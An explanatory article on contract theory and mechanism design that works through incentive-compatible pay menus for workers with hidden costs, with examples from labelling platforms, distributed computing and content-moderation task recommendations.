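# Designing rewards for workers whose types are private: what a platform can achieve when it knows only the distribution

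## The problem: setting rewards for workers you cannot tell apart

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who have different information. In one of its standard problems, a firm, public agency or online platform has several kinds of work to assign. Workers differ in the time, strain or lost opportunities each kind involves for them, and only the worker knows these. The hiring party knows roughly how common each type of worker is, but not which type a particular worker is. It has to choose tasks and pay so that workers acting in their own interest end up in the work that suits them.

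In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the subject's central idea. Over the next decade it grew into mechanism design, the study of what rules a designer can usefully set when the people subject to them hold private information. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) said that economists had always counted scarce resources among the limits on what a society can do, and now had to count people's incentives as well.

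Economists call the party that sets tasks and pay the *principal* and the worker the *agent*. A worker's *type* is whatever the worker knows about themselves and the principal does not, such as speed, skill or a dislike of night work. The principal's probability distribution over types is its *prior*. *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984) allows the prior to be read either as the principal's own estimate about a single worker or as the actual mix of types in a large pool. The second reading is usually the natural one for a platform.

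### Why paying each worker their cost fails

Suppose an image-labelling platform has two tasks, a batch of 60 images worth $12 to the platform and a batch of 100 images worth $17. Each image takes 10 cents' worth of time and effort from a quick worker and 15 cents' worth from a slow one. A worker who takes neither task gains nothing. A quick worker on the large batch creates $17 of value at a cost of $10, a gain of $7, compared with $6 on the small batch. A slow worker creates a gain of $2 on the large batch and $3 on the small one. The total gain is therefore highest when quick workers take the large batch and slow workers take the small one.

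If the platform knew each worker's type, it would offer each quick worker $10 for the large batch and each slow worker $9 for the small one, and both types would just break even. In this *full-information benchmark*, the principal picks the task with the largest gain for each type, pays exactly enough to secure the worker, and keeps the rest. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that delegation then costs the principal nothing, because it earns what it would have earned by doing the work itself at the worker's cost.

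Suppose the platform publishes those two offers to everybody. A quick worker who takes the large batch earns $10 for $10 of effort, but one who takes the small batch earns $9 for $6 of effort and keeps $3. Slow workers also take the small batch, since the large one would lose them $5, so nobody does the large batch. Each worker has made a *best response*, the choice that gives their type the highest payoff under the rules on offer. Asking workers about their costs first does not help if the platform then pays them according to their answers, because quick workers will claim to be slow.

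Economists call this problem *adverse selection* when types are hidden before the contract begins. Laffont and Martimort say "hidden knowledge" would be a better name, because adverse selection is strictly only one possible consequence of it, but economists still use the older term. *Moral hazard* is the problem of hidden effort after the contract begins. For example, a worker of any type might accept the large batch and then click through it without looking at the images. For now, suppose the platform can check the finished work, so that only the type is hidden.

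The order of moves matters:

1. The worker learns their own type.
2. The platform publishes a *menu*, a set of options that each pair a task with a payment.
3. The worker picks one option, or declines them all and takes the *outside option*, the best alternative elsewhere.
4. The worker does the task.
5. The platform pays the amount on the menu.

Laffont and Martimort use essentially this order. They also assume that both sides know the prior, that the worker cannot negotiate over the menu, and that the platform is bound by the contract, which a court will enforce. This last assumption matters because a worker's choice at step 3 reveals their type, and a platform free to rewrite the terms could use that knowledge to cut the pay at step 5.

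### The two conditions on a menu

Write q for the task, t for the payment and θ for the worker's type. Doing task q costs type θ the amount c(q, θ), so the worker's payoff is t − c(q, θ). The principal intends the option (q(θ), t(θ)) for type θ. *Incentive compatibility* (IC) requires, for every pair of types θ and θ′,

t(θ) − c(q(θ), θ) ≥ t(θ′) − c(q(θ′), θ).

No type may gain by taking the option meant for another. Both sides of this constraint use the cost of the true type θ, because a quick worker who takes the slow worker's batch still labels it at a quick worker's speed, which is why they may be tempted to take it.

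*Individual rationality* (IR), which many authors call the participation constraint, requires for every type that is meant to take part

t(θ) − c(q(θ), θ) ≥ u(θ),

where u(θ) is the value of that type's outside option. Much of the literature sets u(θ) to zero for everyone, an assumption that Laffont and Martimort themselves call debatable. People with better skills often have better alternatives, and for staff who already hold a job the relevant alternative may be the workload they have now.

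If the labelling platform keeps the small batch at $9, slow workers just break even, which satisfies IR. Quick workers could make $3 on the small batch, so they prefer the large one if its price less $10 is at least $3, which requires a price of at least $13. Slow workers avoid the large batch as long as it pays no more than $15. Any price from $13 to $15 therefore sorts the workers correctly. At $13 quick workers are indifferent, but the theory assumes that indifferent workers do what the principal intended, and an extra cent would make them strictly prefer the large batch. The $3 they keep at a price of $13 is their *information rent*, the surplus they get because the platform cannot identify them.

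### Other workers, and the moment of joining

So far a worker's payoff has depended only on that worker's own choice. Suppose instead that the platform has a single large batch and collects a report from every worker before it decides who gets it. IC now comes in two strengths. Under *dominant-strategy* IC an honest report is best for each worker whatever the others report. Under *Bayesian* IC an honest report is best on average, given the prior over the other workers' types and given that the others are honest. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare write the Bayesian condition as an expectation. With i for the worker in question and θ₋ᵢ for everyone else's types, it reads in the present notation

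E[tᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − c(qᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)] ≥ E[tᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − c(qᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)],

where the average runs over θ₋ᵢ, given worker i's own type.

An example from Myerson's lecture meets the weaker condition but fails the stronger. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. Each reports privately to a mediator. If the reports are $0 and $100, they trade at $50. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $20, they trade at $20 with probability 5/6. If the reports are $80 and $100, they trade at $80 with the same probability. Otherwise they do not trade. A seller who values the object at $0 expects $33.33 whether he reports honestly or claims $80, so honesty is a best response. But if he knew the buyer had reported $100, he would expect $50 from honesty and about $67 from lying, so the plan works only while the reports stay confidential.

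Bayesian IC is easier to satisfy, but it relies on everyone having correct beliefs about everyone else. The choice between the two does not arise when a single worker faces a published menu with no limit on places, because the worker has no other reports to consider.

IR also varies in strength, depending on what the worker knows when deciding whether to join. *Interim* IR applies when the worker knows their own type but not the other reports or any random outcome, and it requires the expected payoff to at least match the outside option. *Ex post* IR requires the actual payoff to at least match it in every outcome. Suppose a job costs the worker $7 and pays $16 or nothing with equal probability. The expected gain is $1, so the job satisfies interim IR, but it fails ex post IR because the worker loses $7 half the time. The two conditions coincide when there is one worker and a fixed payment,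 which may be why Laffont and Martimort use "ex post" for the type-by-type condition that most authors call interim.

An even weaker condition, *ex ante* IR, applies when workers sign before they learn their own type. It requires only that the job be worth taking on average across types. Laffont and Martimort show that if such workers do not mind risk, the principal in their basic model can reach the full-information benchmark, for instance by selling the worker the whole proceeds of the job for a fixed fee. But workers who turn out to be slow make a loss, so someone has to hold them to the contract. A platform cannot count on that if its workers can log off at any time.

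### Reports and published pay schedules

A principal could use much more elaborate procedures than publishing two prices, such as interviewing workers, running auctions or bargaining in rounds, and it could never search through them all. The *revelation principle* narrows the search to *direct mechanisms*, in which workers just report their types and honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that everyone's strategy is a best response to the others'. For any equilibrium of any procedure, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome.

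The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), its background paper for the prize, gives a short proof, roughly as follows. Suppose a worker of type θ sends the message m(θ), such as a bid or a completed form, under the original procedure. Now consider a new procedure that asks for the worker's type and, if the answer is θ′, does whatever the original would have done after m(θ′). If a worker of type θ could gain by answering θ′, they could also have gained in the original procedure by sending m(θ′) instead of m(θ). But m(θ) was a best response, so no such gain exists. Answering honestly is therefore optimal, and it leads to the same outcome as the original procedure.

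Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, for dominant strategies. Several economists extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, including Myerson in 1979, and in 1982 Myerson extended it to moral hazard as well. In the 1982 version, a mediator collects the workers' reports and recommends an action to each worker. The mediator's recommendations already account for any lies and disobedience in the original equilibrium, so workers gain nothing by lying or disobeying.

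The Academy's paper warns that the principle's honest equilibrium may not be the only one, and workers might settle into a worse one. Workers may also deal with several principals at once, as a driver with two apps open does. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows that the simple version of the principle can then fail, although menus still work. One reason is that an option nobody picks may still matter, because having it on one principal's menu deters another from changing its offer. A direct mechanism loses this deterrent because it contains only the options that some type chooses.

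With one principal and one worker at a time, a platform can publish a pay schedule instead of running a direct mechanism. The *taxation principle*, which Martimort and Stole credit to Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet, holds that any truthful direct mechanism is equivalent to such a schedule. Guesnerie and Laffont sketch the argument. The platform lists every pair of task and payment that the mechanism assigns to some type. No task can appear with two different payments, because the types due the smaller payment would have misreported to get the larger one. The platform then publishes the list and pays for nothing else. Each worker has the same options as under the direct mechanism, and so chooses the task and payment that a truthful report would have brought. Conversely, a published schedule is itself a procedure in which the worker's message is the name of a task, so by the revelation principle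 it has an equivalent direct mechanism.

This simplifies the platform's problem. It can calculate rewards as if workers truthfully reported their types, then post a list of rewards that doesn't mention types. The list needs no more options than there are types.

### What rewards can implement, and what the principal would choose

It pays to keep two questions apart, as Guesnerie and Laffont do. The first is which assignments of workers to tasks any scheme of rewards could bring about. Write the IC condition for quick workers and the one for slow workers, and add them together. The payments cancel, and what remains is

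c(large, quick) + c(small, slow) ≤ c(small, quick) + c(large, slow).

The intended assignment must cost the two workers no more in total than the swapped one. On the labelling platform, the intended assignment costs $19 and the swapped one costs $21, so the condition holds. With two types, this condition is also sufficient. Whenever it holds, some gap between the two payments leads each worker to choose the work intended for them, and the principal can raise both payments by the same amount until everyone wants to take part.

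Suppose slow workers are slow because they are careful, and the platform would rather have them on the large batch. They will move there only if it pays at least $6 more than the small one. Quick workers will move for anything above $4, so no pair of prices puts the slow workers on the large batch and leaves the quick ones on the small, however much the platform spends. Laffont and Martimort discuss this kind of conflict under the name *non-responsiveness*, and in the sharp cases the platform does best by giving every type the same task. With more than two types there are more comparisons to satisfy, but in the standard one-dimensional models they reduce to a requirement that the assignment move in one direction as the type changes.

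The prior appears nowhere in these calculations. It comes in with the second question, which is the choice among the menus that do work. A principal who cannot see types has to judge a menu by its expected profit. If a share ν of the pool is quick, the menu with prices of $13 and $9 earns

ν(17 − 13) + (1 − ν)(12 − 9) = 3 + ν

dollars per worker. The platform could instead withdraw the small batch and offer only the large one at $10. Slow workers would leave, quick workers would lose their tempting alternative, and the platform would earn 7ν. The second menu is better once more than half the pool is quick. Both menus satisfy IC for everybody, and both satisfy IR for the workers they are meant to attract, so only the mix of types decides between them.

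With full information, the platform would have earned 3 + 4ν per worker. Guesnerie and Laffont treat the gap between this benchmark and the earnings from the best available menu as the cost of the missing information. If one-third of the pool is quick, the gap is $1 per worker, out of a possible $4.33. The gap is zero for a government planner who regards payments to workers as transfers, provided rewards can implement the benchmark assignment. A platform that counts every dollar it pays workers as a cost will normally earn less than the benchmark.

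## A worked example with two types of worker

The labelling platform had two batches of fixed size, so it could choose only their prices and whether to offer both. Most principals can also change how much work a job contains, which gives them another way to limit information rents.

Suppose a job of size q is worth 10q − q²/2 dollars to a platform. The next unit of work is worth about 10 − q dollars, so each unit adds less than the one before. A worker of type θ incurs a cost of θq, where θ is $2 a unit for half the workers and $4 a unit for the other half. Workers who decline every job gain nothing. The platform knows all of this except which workers have the low cost.

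### Building the menu

If the platform could see types, it would enlarge each worker's job until the next unit was worth what it cost the worker. Setting 10 − q equal to 2 gives a job of size 8 for low-cost workers, and setting it equal to 4 gives a job of size 6 for high-cost workers. The platform would pay each worker's cost, which is $16 for the large job and $24 for the small one. The large job is worth $48 to the platform and the small one $42, so its profits would be $32 and $18, an average of $25.

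These offers fail when published as a menu, as the labelling platform's did. Low-cost workers gain $12 from the small job and nothing from the large one, so everybody takes the small job and the platform earns $18 from each worker.

The simplest fix, which also worked for the labelling batches, is to keep both job sizes and raise the pay for the large job. Raising it to $28 still doesn't attract high-cost workers. The platform earns $20 from each low-cost worker and $18 from each high-cost one, or $19 on average. Every worker does the job that suits them, and the total gain is as large as it would be with full information, but workers keep an average of $6 each as rent.

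The platform can do better by making the small job smaller. Suppose it cuts the job to size 5 and pays $20, which still lets high-cost workers break even. A low-cost worker would now gain only $10 by taking the small job, so the platform can cut the pay for the large job to $26. It earns 50 cents less on each high-cost worker but saves $2 on each low-cost one. The table shows the results for other sizes of the small job, with the large job always at size 8.

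| Size of small job | Pay for small job | Pay for large job | Rent of a low-cost worker | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $24 | $28 | $12 | $19.00 |
| 5 | $20 | $26 | $10 | $19.75 |
| 4 | $16 | $24 | $8 | $20.00 |
| 3 | $12 | $22 | $6 | $19.75 |
| No small job | – | $16 | $0 | $16.00 |

In general, a small job of size s has to pay 4s, and a low-cost worker could do it for 2s. Their rent is therefore 2s, the difference in unit costs times the size of the small job. Average profit is

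½(32 − 2s) + ½(6s − s²/2) = 16 + 2s − s²/4,

which is highest at s = 4. The best menu offers size 8 for $24 and size 4 for $16, and it earns the platform $20.

That is $5 less than the full-information benchmark. Rent accounts for $4 of the shortfall, since half the workers receive $8. The other $1 is waste, because high-cost workers don't do two further units each that they would do for $8 and that are worth $10 to the platform. A regulator could order the platform to return to sizes 8 and 6 and pay $28 and $24. The total gain would rise by $1 per worker, but the platform would lose $1 per worker and each low-cost worker would gain $4. In a real workforce, economists have to estimate these losses from what workers do, as they have for survey interviewers in France.

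### Why only the small job shrinks

The menu has to satisfy four conditions, an IC and an IR condition for each type. Economists say that a condition *binds* when it holds with equality, so that the principal has no slack left to exploit. On the best menu two of them bind:

- Low-cost workers gain $8 from the large job and would gain $8 from the small one, so their IC condition binds.
- High-cost workers receive $16 for work that costs them $16, so their IR condition binds.

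The other two conditions hold with slack. Low-cost workers gain $8 when they need only $0, and high-cost workers would lose $8 on the large job. If either of the binding conditions had slack, the platform could cut some workers' pay without changing anyone's choice.

The rent does not depend on the size of the large job, because the platform pays it to keep low-cost workers from choosing the small job. Cutting the large job from 8 to 7 would save no rent and would lose 50 cents of value on each low-cost worker. So the most efficient type keeps its full-information job, a result economists call "no distortion at the top".

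Shrinking the small job saves $2 in rent on each low-cost worker for every unit removed. The first cuts lose very little, because at size 6 the last bit of work is worth only just what it costs a high-cost worker. Mussa and Rosen (1978) make the same argument in *Monopoly and Product Quality* about a seller who degrades a cheap product to charge more for a good one. The loss from a small reduction in quality is second-order and the gain is first-order, so some reduction is always profitable. The platform stops at size 4, where the next cut would lose as much on high-cost workers as it saved on low-cost ones.

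The example so far assumes that both types have the same outside option. Suppose instead that low-cost workers can make a gain of $12 elsewhere. The platform must then pay them $28 for the large job whatever else it offers, so it gains nothing by shrinking the small job below 6. It earns $19, the same as it would with full information. If low-cost workers can make a gain of $20 elsewhere, the large job has to pay $36, and now high-cost workers want it because they can do it for $32. The platform then has to stop high-cost workers from imitating low-cost ones, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Laffont and Martimort call this *countervailing incentives*.

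### How the mix of workers changes the menu

Let ν be the share of low-cost workers. Enlarging the small job by one unit now adds 6 − s dollars of value on each of the 1 − ν high-cost workers and $2 of rent on each of the ν low-cost workers. The two effects balance when

10 − s = 4 + 2ν/(1 − ν).

The left side is what another unit is worth to the platform. The right side is the high-cost worker's actual cost plus a charge for the rent that the unit creates for other workers. Economists call this sum the *virtual cost*, a term that Laffont and Martimort trace to Myerson. In an evenly mixed pool, the virtual cost of a high-cost worker is $6 a unit, so the small job has size 4.

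| Share of low-cost workers | Size of small job | Rent of a low-cost worker | Average profit | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.33 | $10.67 | $18.67 | $21.50 |
| 1/2 | 4 | $8.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| 2/3 | 2 | $4.00 | $22.00 | $27.33 |
| 3/4 | 0 | $0 | $24.00 | $28.50 |

As low-cost workers become more common, the platform earns more and each low-cost worker earns less. When there are many high-cost workers, the platform wants a lot of work from them and accepts the rent it must pay low-cost workers as a result. As high-cost workers become scarce, it gives up most of their output to save on that rent. Once three quarters of workers are low-cost, the virtual cost of a high-cost worker reaches $10 a unit, which is what the first unit is worth. From that point on, the platform drops the small job and offers only a job of size 8 for $16. High-cost workers leave,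 though each could have produced a gain of $18, and low-cost workers just break even.

The platform excludes high-cost workers at a smaller low-cost share if taking a job has a fixed cost. Suppose every worker spends $2 worth of time reading the instructions. The platform then has to pay $2 more for either job, and the small job is worth keeping only while its size is at least 2. The platform therefore drops high-cost workers once the low-cost share passes two thirds, and the small job disappears at size 2 instead of shrinking to zero. An outside option worth $2 to every worker has the same effect. If the first small amount of work were extremely valuable and there were no fixed costs, the platform would never exclude anyone.

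If a platform also has some evidence about an individual worker's type, Laffont and Martimort advise updating the prior and offering the menu that suits the updated one. Suppose past records identify a worker's type correctly three times in four, and the pool is evenly split between the two types. The platform offers workers marked as low-cost only the large job at $16, and offers those marked as high-cost a menu that includes a small job of size 5.33. Average profit rises from $20 to $21.33. But a low-cost worker gains nothing when the record is right and $10.67 when it is wrong, so this works only with evidence that workers cannot influence. If the platform used a speed test, for example, quick workers would have an incentive to slow down.

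### Does missing information always mean fewer recruits?

In this example, the platform employs both types if it can see each worker's type, and may drop one if it cannot. But Ding, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Distributed Coded Machine Learning*, found that a platform with less information does not always recruit fewer types.

The platform spreads a large calculation over many people's computers, adding redundancy to the data so that it can recover the answer before the slowest machines have finished. Machines differ in average speed and start-up time, and owners differ in what an hour of computing costs them. The platform knows the machines' characteristics and how many workers of each type there are, but not each owner's hourly cost. Every owner has to wait until the round ends, so their cost depends on how long the round takes, not on their share of the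 work. Giving a machine less to do would therefore not make its place less attractive to others, so the platform can choose only whom to recruit and how much to pay.

Ding and colleagues proved that the order of recruitment depends only on the owner's cost divided by a measure of performance that combines speed and start-up time. Whether or not the platform knows each owner's cost, it recruits every type whose cost-performance ratio is below some cut-off. If it has complete information, it pays each owner their cost. Otherwise, it pays everyone at the ratio of the most expensive type it recruits, adjusted for performance, so all the other recruits earn a rent.

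The two cut-offs can differ in either direction. Ding and colleagues report a simulation with ten types and about 1,400 workers in which the platform recruited four types with incomplete information and only three with complete information. They explain that the platform accepted slightly higher payments to avoid a long running time.

Suppose four types of worker each have the same total computing capacity, with cost-performance ratios of $1, $7, $9 and $9.95. Delay costs the platform $4 if it recruits the three cheapest types and $3 if it recruits all four. With complete information, adding the $9.95 type raises the average rate the platform pays from $5.67 to $6.74, which is more than the $1 it saves on delay. With incomplete information, the platform pays everyone $9 when it recruits three types and $9.95 when it recruits all four, so adding the last type raises the rate by 95 cents, which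 is less than the $1 saved.

Ding and colleagues also found that the loss from missing information disappears in very large pools, above about 3,400 workers in their simulation. The platform then recruits only the cheapest type, with or without the information, so those workers have no other recruited type to imitate. The loss does not fall steadily as the pool grows, because it can rise when the platform recruits an extra type. In a further simulation, the platform knew only that each worker had a 10 per cent chance of being each type. The additional loss vanished above about 400 workers, since the actual mix in a large pool is close to the expected one.

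### A continuous range of costs

Real workers have more than two possible costs, so suppose that a worker's cost θ can take any value from $2 to $4, all equally likely. The share of workers whose cost is at most θ is then F(θ) = (θ − 2)/2, and the density of workers at θ is f(θ) = ½.

A worker whose cost is one cent a unit lower than a neighbour's can do the neighbour's job and keep an extra cent on every unit. So, moving down the range of costs, each worker's gain has to grow at a rate equal to the size of the job. The worker with θ = 4 breaks even, and the gain of any other type is the sum of the job sizes above it:

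U(θ) = ∫ q(x) dx, from x = θ to x = 4.

Enlarging the job of type x therefore raises the rent of every worker with a lower cost, and F(x) of the pool have one. The platform has to set that rent against the extra output of the workers at x, whose density is f(x). This gives the virtual cost in its general form,

θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

which is 2θ − 2 in this example. The platform enlarges each job until 10 − q equals 2θ − 2, so that q(θ) = 12 − 2θ.

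Job sizes run from 8 for the lowest-cost workers to 4 for the highest-cost workers. With full information they would be 10 − θ, running from 8 to 6. The lowest-cost workers again get the efficient job size, because nobody has a cost below $2, so F(2) is zero. Everyone else does less than they would with full information, and the reduction grows with their cost.

Adding up the job sizes gives a rent of θ² − 12θ + 32. Pay is rent plus cost, or 32 − θ². To publish a schedule that does not mention types, the platform replaces θ with (12 − q)/2, the type that should choose size q. The result is

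T(q) = 6q − q²/4 − 4.

Workers sort themselves correctly under this schedule. At size q, the next unit of work adds 6 − q/2 dollars to a worker's pay, and this amount falls as the job grows. A worker keeps choosing larger jobs until the extra pay falls to their own cost per unit, θ, which happens at the intended size, q = 12 − 2θ. For example, a worker with θ = 3 gains $5 by choosing size 6, which pays $23 and costs them $18. They would gain only $4.75 at size 5 or size 7. A worker with θ = 4 breaks even at size 4, which pays $16, and would lose money at every other size on the schedule.

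The platform earns about $18.67 per worker with this schedule, compared with $24.67 with full information. Of the $6 difference, $5.33 is rent and the remaining 67 cents is lost output.

### Keeping the jobs in order

The calculation for a continuous range compared each worker only with close neighbours. This is enough because two properties ensure that a worker who would not imitate a neighbour would not imitate someone much further away either.

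One is *single crossing*, which means that a high-θ worker always needs more pay than a low-θ worker to make up for an extra unit of work, whatever the size of the job. An indifference curve joins the combinations of job size and pay that a worker finds equally good, and under single crossing the curves of any two types cross only once. The condition would fail if, for example, some workers were faster than others on short jobs and slower on long ones.

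The other is *monotonicity*, which requires that a worker with a higher cost never gets a larger job. It follows from adding the IC conditions of any two types, as with the labelling batches. Take three types with costs of 2, 3 and 4. If the worker at 2 does not envy the worker at 3, their gain exceeds that worker's by at least the size of job 3, the job meant for the worker at 3. Likewise, if the worker at 3 does not envy the worker at 4, their gain exceeds that worker's by at least the size of job 4. The gain of the worker at 2 therefore exceeds that of the worker at 4 by at least job 3 plus job 4. By monotonicity, this sum is at least twice job 4, which is the gap needed to stop the worker at 2 from imitating the worker at 4.

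The platform's formula satisfies monotonicity only if virtual cost rises with actual cost. Laffont and Martimort note that this holds for most of the familiar single-peaked distributions, but it can fail when costs are unevenly distributed. Suppose half the workers have a cost of $2, one tenth have $3 and four tenths have $4. A unit of work for the $3 group creates a dollar of rent for each of the $2 workers, who outnumber that group five to one, so its virtual cost is 3 + 5 = $8. The $4 group's virtual cost is 4 + 0.6/0.4 = $5.50. The formula would give jobs of size 8, 2 and 4.5. No payments can implement these jobs, because the $4 workers would have a larger job than the $3 workers.

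The remedy is *ironing*. The platform gives the $3 and $4 workers the same job and sets its size by their average virtual cost, weighted by their numbers:

(0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.50)/0.5 = $6.

This gives size 4, so the platform returns to the menu of size 8 for $24 and size 4 for $16. The $3 workers now gain $4 from the small job and would gain nothing from the large one.

Mussa and Rosen found this averaging rule in their product-line model, where the seller assigns one quality to a group of different customers. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gave a general procedure for finding such groups. Adapted to costs, the procedure ranks workers from lowest to highest cost and keeps a running total of virtual cost. In the lumpy pool the total is 1.0 after the first 50 per cent of workers, 1.8 after 60 per cent and 4.0 after everyone. The slope of the running total is the virtual cost,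 and it falls where it should rise. The procedure therefore replaces the running total with the highest curve that never lies above it and whose slope never falls. Between 50 and 100 per cent that curve is a straight line with a slope of 6, which is the ironed virtual cost. Toikka (2016), in *Ironing without control*, extended the technique to more general objectives than Myerson's.

### Taxes, products, auctions and regulated firms

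Economists worked out most of this theory for problems other than hiring. In 1971 James Mirrlees studied how a government should tax income when it can see what people earn but not how able they are. If it takes too much from high earners, able people can work less and pass for less able ones. Laffont and Martimort credit Mirrlees with an early use of the method of comparing each type with its closest neighbours. Single crossing is also called the Spence–Mirrlees condition.

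Mussa and Rosen applied the method to a firm selling several qualities of one product. Keen customers correspond to low-cost workers and get the quality they would have bought in a competitive market. Everyone else gets lower quality than they would have bought there, or nothing. The seller also offers a wider range of qualities than competition would provide to the same customers, just as the platform's jobs run from 4 to 8 when the efficient ones run from 6 to 8. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) still treat this as the canonical model of such screening. Maskin and Riley showed that quantity discounts and quality ranges belong to one family of principal-agent problems, and they covered auctions in a companion paper.

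Myerson solved the problem for several competing buyers. The seller computes a virtual value for each bidder, the bidder's value minus a charge for rent, and sells to the bidder with the highest one, provided it exceeds what the object is worth to the seller. With a single buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and an object worthless to the seller, the best policy is to ask $50 and refuse anything less. Half the time there is no sale, although one would benefit both sides. The platform makes the same kind of exclusion when it drops high-cost workers. Myerson also observed that bidders would still take part and answer honestly even if the seller had the prior wrong. The same is true of the two-job menu. If three quarters of the pool turned out to have low costs, everyone would still choose the intended job, but the platform would earn $22 when it could have earned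 $24.

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) replaces the principal with a regulator who sets a monopoly's prices and subsidies according to the costs it reports, and who cares about the firm's profit as well as about consumers. In Laffont and Martimort's two-type version, a regulator who values a dollar of profit at α dollars multiplies the charge for rent by 1 − α. Under the same rule, a platform that valued its workers' gains at half its own would set the small job at size 5 instead of 4, and one that valued them as much as its own would leave it at 6.

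The monopoly in that model cannot change its costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in 1986. Their regulator can observe what a project cost, but cannot tell whether a low cost is due to the firm's natural efficiency or its effort. According to the summary in Laffont and Tirole (1988), the regulator should let firms choose among contracts and share any cost overrun with them in a fixed proportion. A principal who cannot observe effort therefore has to allow for it in the virtual cost as well, since reducing a worker's rent can also weaken their incentive to work hard.

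## Content moderation: steering tired workers away from harmful tasks

Content moderators review posts, images and videos and decide which ones a website should remove. Some of the material shows violence, sexual abuse or terrorism, and a moderator who can cope with it in the morning may not be able to in the afternoon. A moderator's hidden cost can therefore rise during a shift without the employer seeing it, whereas a worker's hidden cost in the two-job example never changed.

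*On the Design of Strategic Task Recommendations for Sustainable Crowdsourcing-Based Content Moderation* (Sanga and Nadendla, 2021) proposed a platform that offers moderation alongside lighter work, such as labelling pictures of animals. Software recommends a task to each worker, who can accept it or choose another. The rewards are meant to lead fresh workers to moderate and tired workers to do something else, although the platform doesn't know who is tired.

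### A recommendation that workers can refuse

The platform has K kinds of task. A worker's type θ consists of a fatigue level, which Sanga and Nadendla divide into four bands, and a ranking of the K tasks. The platform holds a prior π(θ) over these types, and it classes each task as suitable or unsuitable for each type. It recommends a task s. The worker sees the recommendation, chooses a task c and receives

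ψ(c) − κ(θ, c) − μ.

Here ψ(c) is the reward for the task. The mismatch cost κ(θ, c) represents the harm to the worker's mental state and applies only if the task doesn't suit the worker. The cost μ applies only if the worker ignores the recommendation. Sanga and Nadendla attribute it to information overload, the strain of looking through the other tasks. The platform receives φ(c) for a finished task, less a cost λ if the worker ignored the recommendation. A task finished after its deadline earns both sides nothing, but we assume that everyone finishes on time.

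This is a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then best responds to it. The game is Bayesian if the follower has a private type and the leader knows only the probability of each type. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the leader commits to a *mixed strategy*, a probability for each possible action. The follower learns these probabilities but has to respond before seeing which action the leader takes. A burglar, for example, may know that a guard covers the front gate on seven nights out of ten without knowing where the guard is tonight. Sanga and Nadendla's worker has more information than the burglar, because the worker sees the recommendation on the screen before responding.

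### How much more moderation should pay

Suppose there are two tasks, the recommended task s and one other task o. If s suits the worker and o does not, accepting the recommendation brings ψ(s) and refusing it brings ψ(o) − κ(θ, o) − μ. The worker accepts if

μ > ψ(o) − ψ(s) − κ(θ, o).

If s does not suit the worker and o does, accepting brings ψ(s) − κ(θ, s) and refusing brings ψ(o) − μ. The worker refuses if

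μ < ψ(o) − ψ(s) + κ(θ, s).

Sanga and Nadendla join the two requirements into one condition on the rewards:

ψ(o) − ψ(s) − κ(θ, o) < μ < ψ(o) − ψ(s) + κ(θ, s).

The penalty for refusing a task must be large enough to stop workers from leaving a suitable task for better pay, but not so large that they accept an unsuitable one.

A platform that can't see workers' types will sometimes recommend the wrong task, so it wants each worker to end up in the right task whatever it recommends. Suppose moderation suits fresh workers, who lose $1 through boredom if they label pictures, and labelling suits tired workers, who lose $5 if they moderate. Refusing a recommendation costs a worker $1. The table shows what happens if labelling pays $6 and moderation pays $8.

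| Worker | Recommended task | Payoff from moderation | Payoff from labelling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Moderation | $8 | $4 | Moderation |
| Fresh | Labelling | $7 | $5 | Moderation |
| Tired | Moderation | $3 | $5 | Labelling |
| Tired | Labelling | $2 | $6 | Labelling |

Everybody chooses the suitable task. The closest decisions are those that follow a wrong recommendation, so these set the limits on pay. Write Δ for the extra pay for moderation. A fresh worker who is told to label will moderate anyway if Δ − μ is more than −κ(fresh, labelling). A tired worker who is told to moderate will label anyway if −μ is more than Δ − κ(tired, moderation). Together these give

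μ − κ(fresh, labelling) < Δ < κ(tired, moderation) − μ,

which in the example is 0 < Δ < 4. Moderation must pay more than labelling, but less than $4 more.

Suppose the pool also includes mildly tired workers, who belong in labelling too but would lose only $2 by moderating. If moderation pays $8, they accept a recommendation to moderate, because accepting leaves them with $6 and refusing leaves them with $5. To keep them out, the extra pay must be less than $1, so the range shrinks to 0 < Δ < 1. The reduction is the same whether mildly tired workers make up half the pool or one worker in a thousand.

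As with the labelling batches, if perfect sorting is possible, the platform can achieve it without knowing how common each type of worker is. It needs to know only the smallest mismatch cost on each side among the possible types.

The mix of types matters once the window is empty. Each extra dollar of μ narrows the window by $2, so with the two original types it closes when refusing costs $3. Suppose refusing costs $4 and moderation still pays $2 extra. Every worker then accepts whatever the platform recommends. The platform can't tell workers apart, so it has to recommend the same task to all of them or choose at random, and some will do the wrong task. Recommending labelling costs each fresh worker $1, while recommending moderation costs each tired worker $5. To minimize the total cost to workers, the platform should recommend moderation only if more than five-sixths of them are fresh.

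The platform could get around this by giving everyone the same recommendation and changing the pay. If it recommended labelling to everyone and paid between $3 and $9 extra for moderation, fresh workers would refuse the recommendation and moderate, while tired workers would accept it and label. But every fresh worker would bear the $4 cost of refusing. If the platform doesn't let workers refuse, no difference in pay will separate the two groups.

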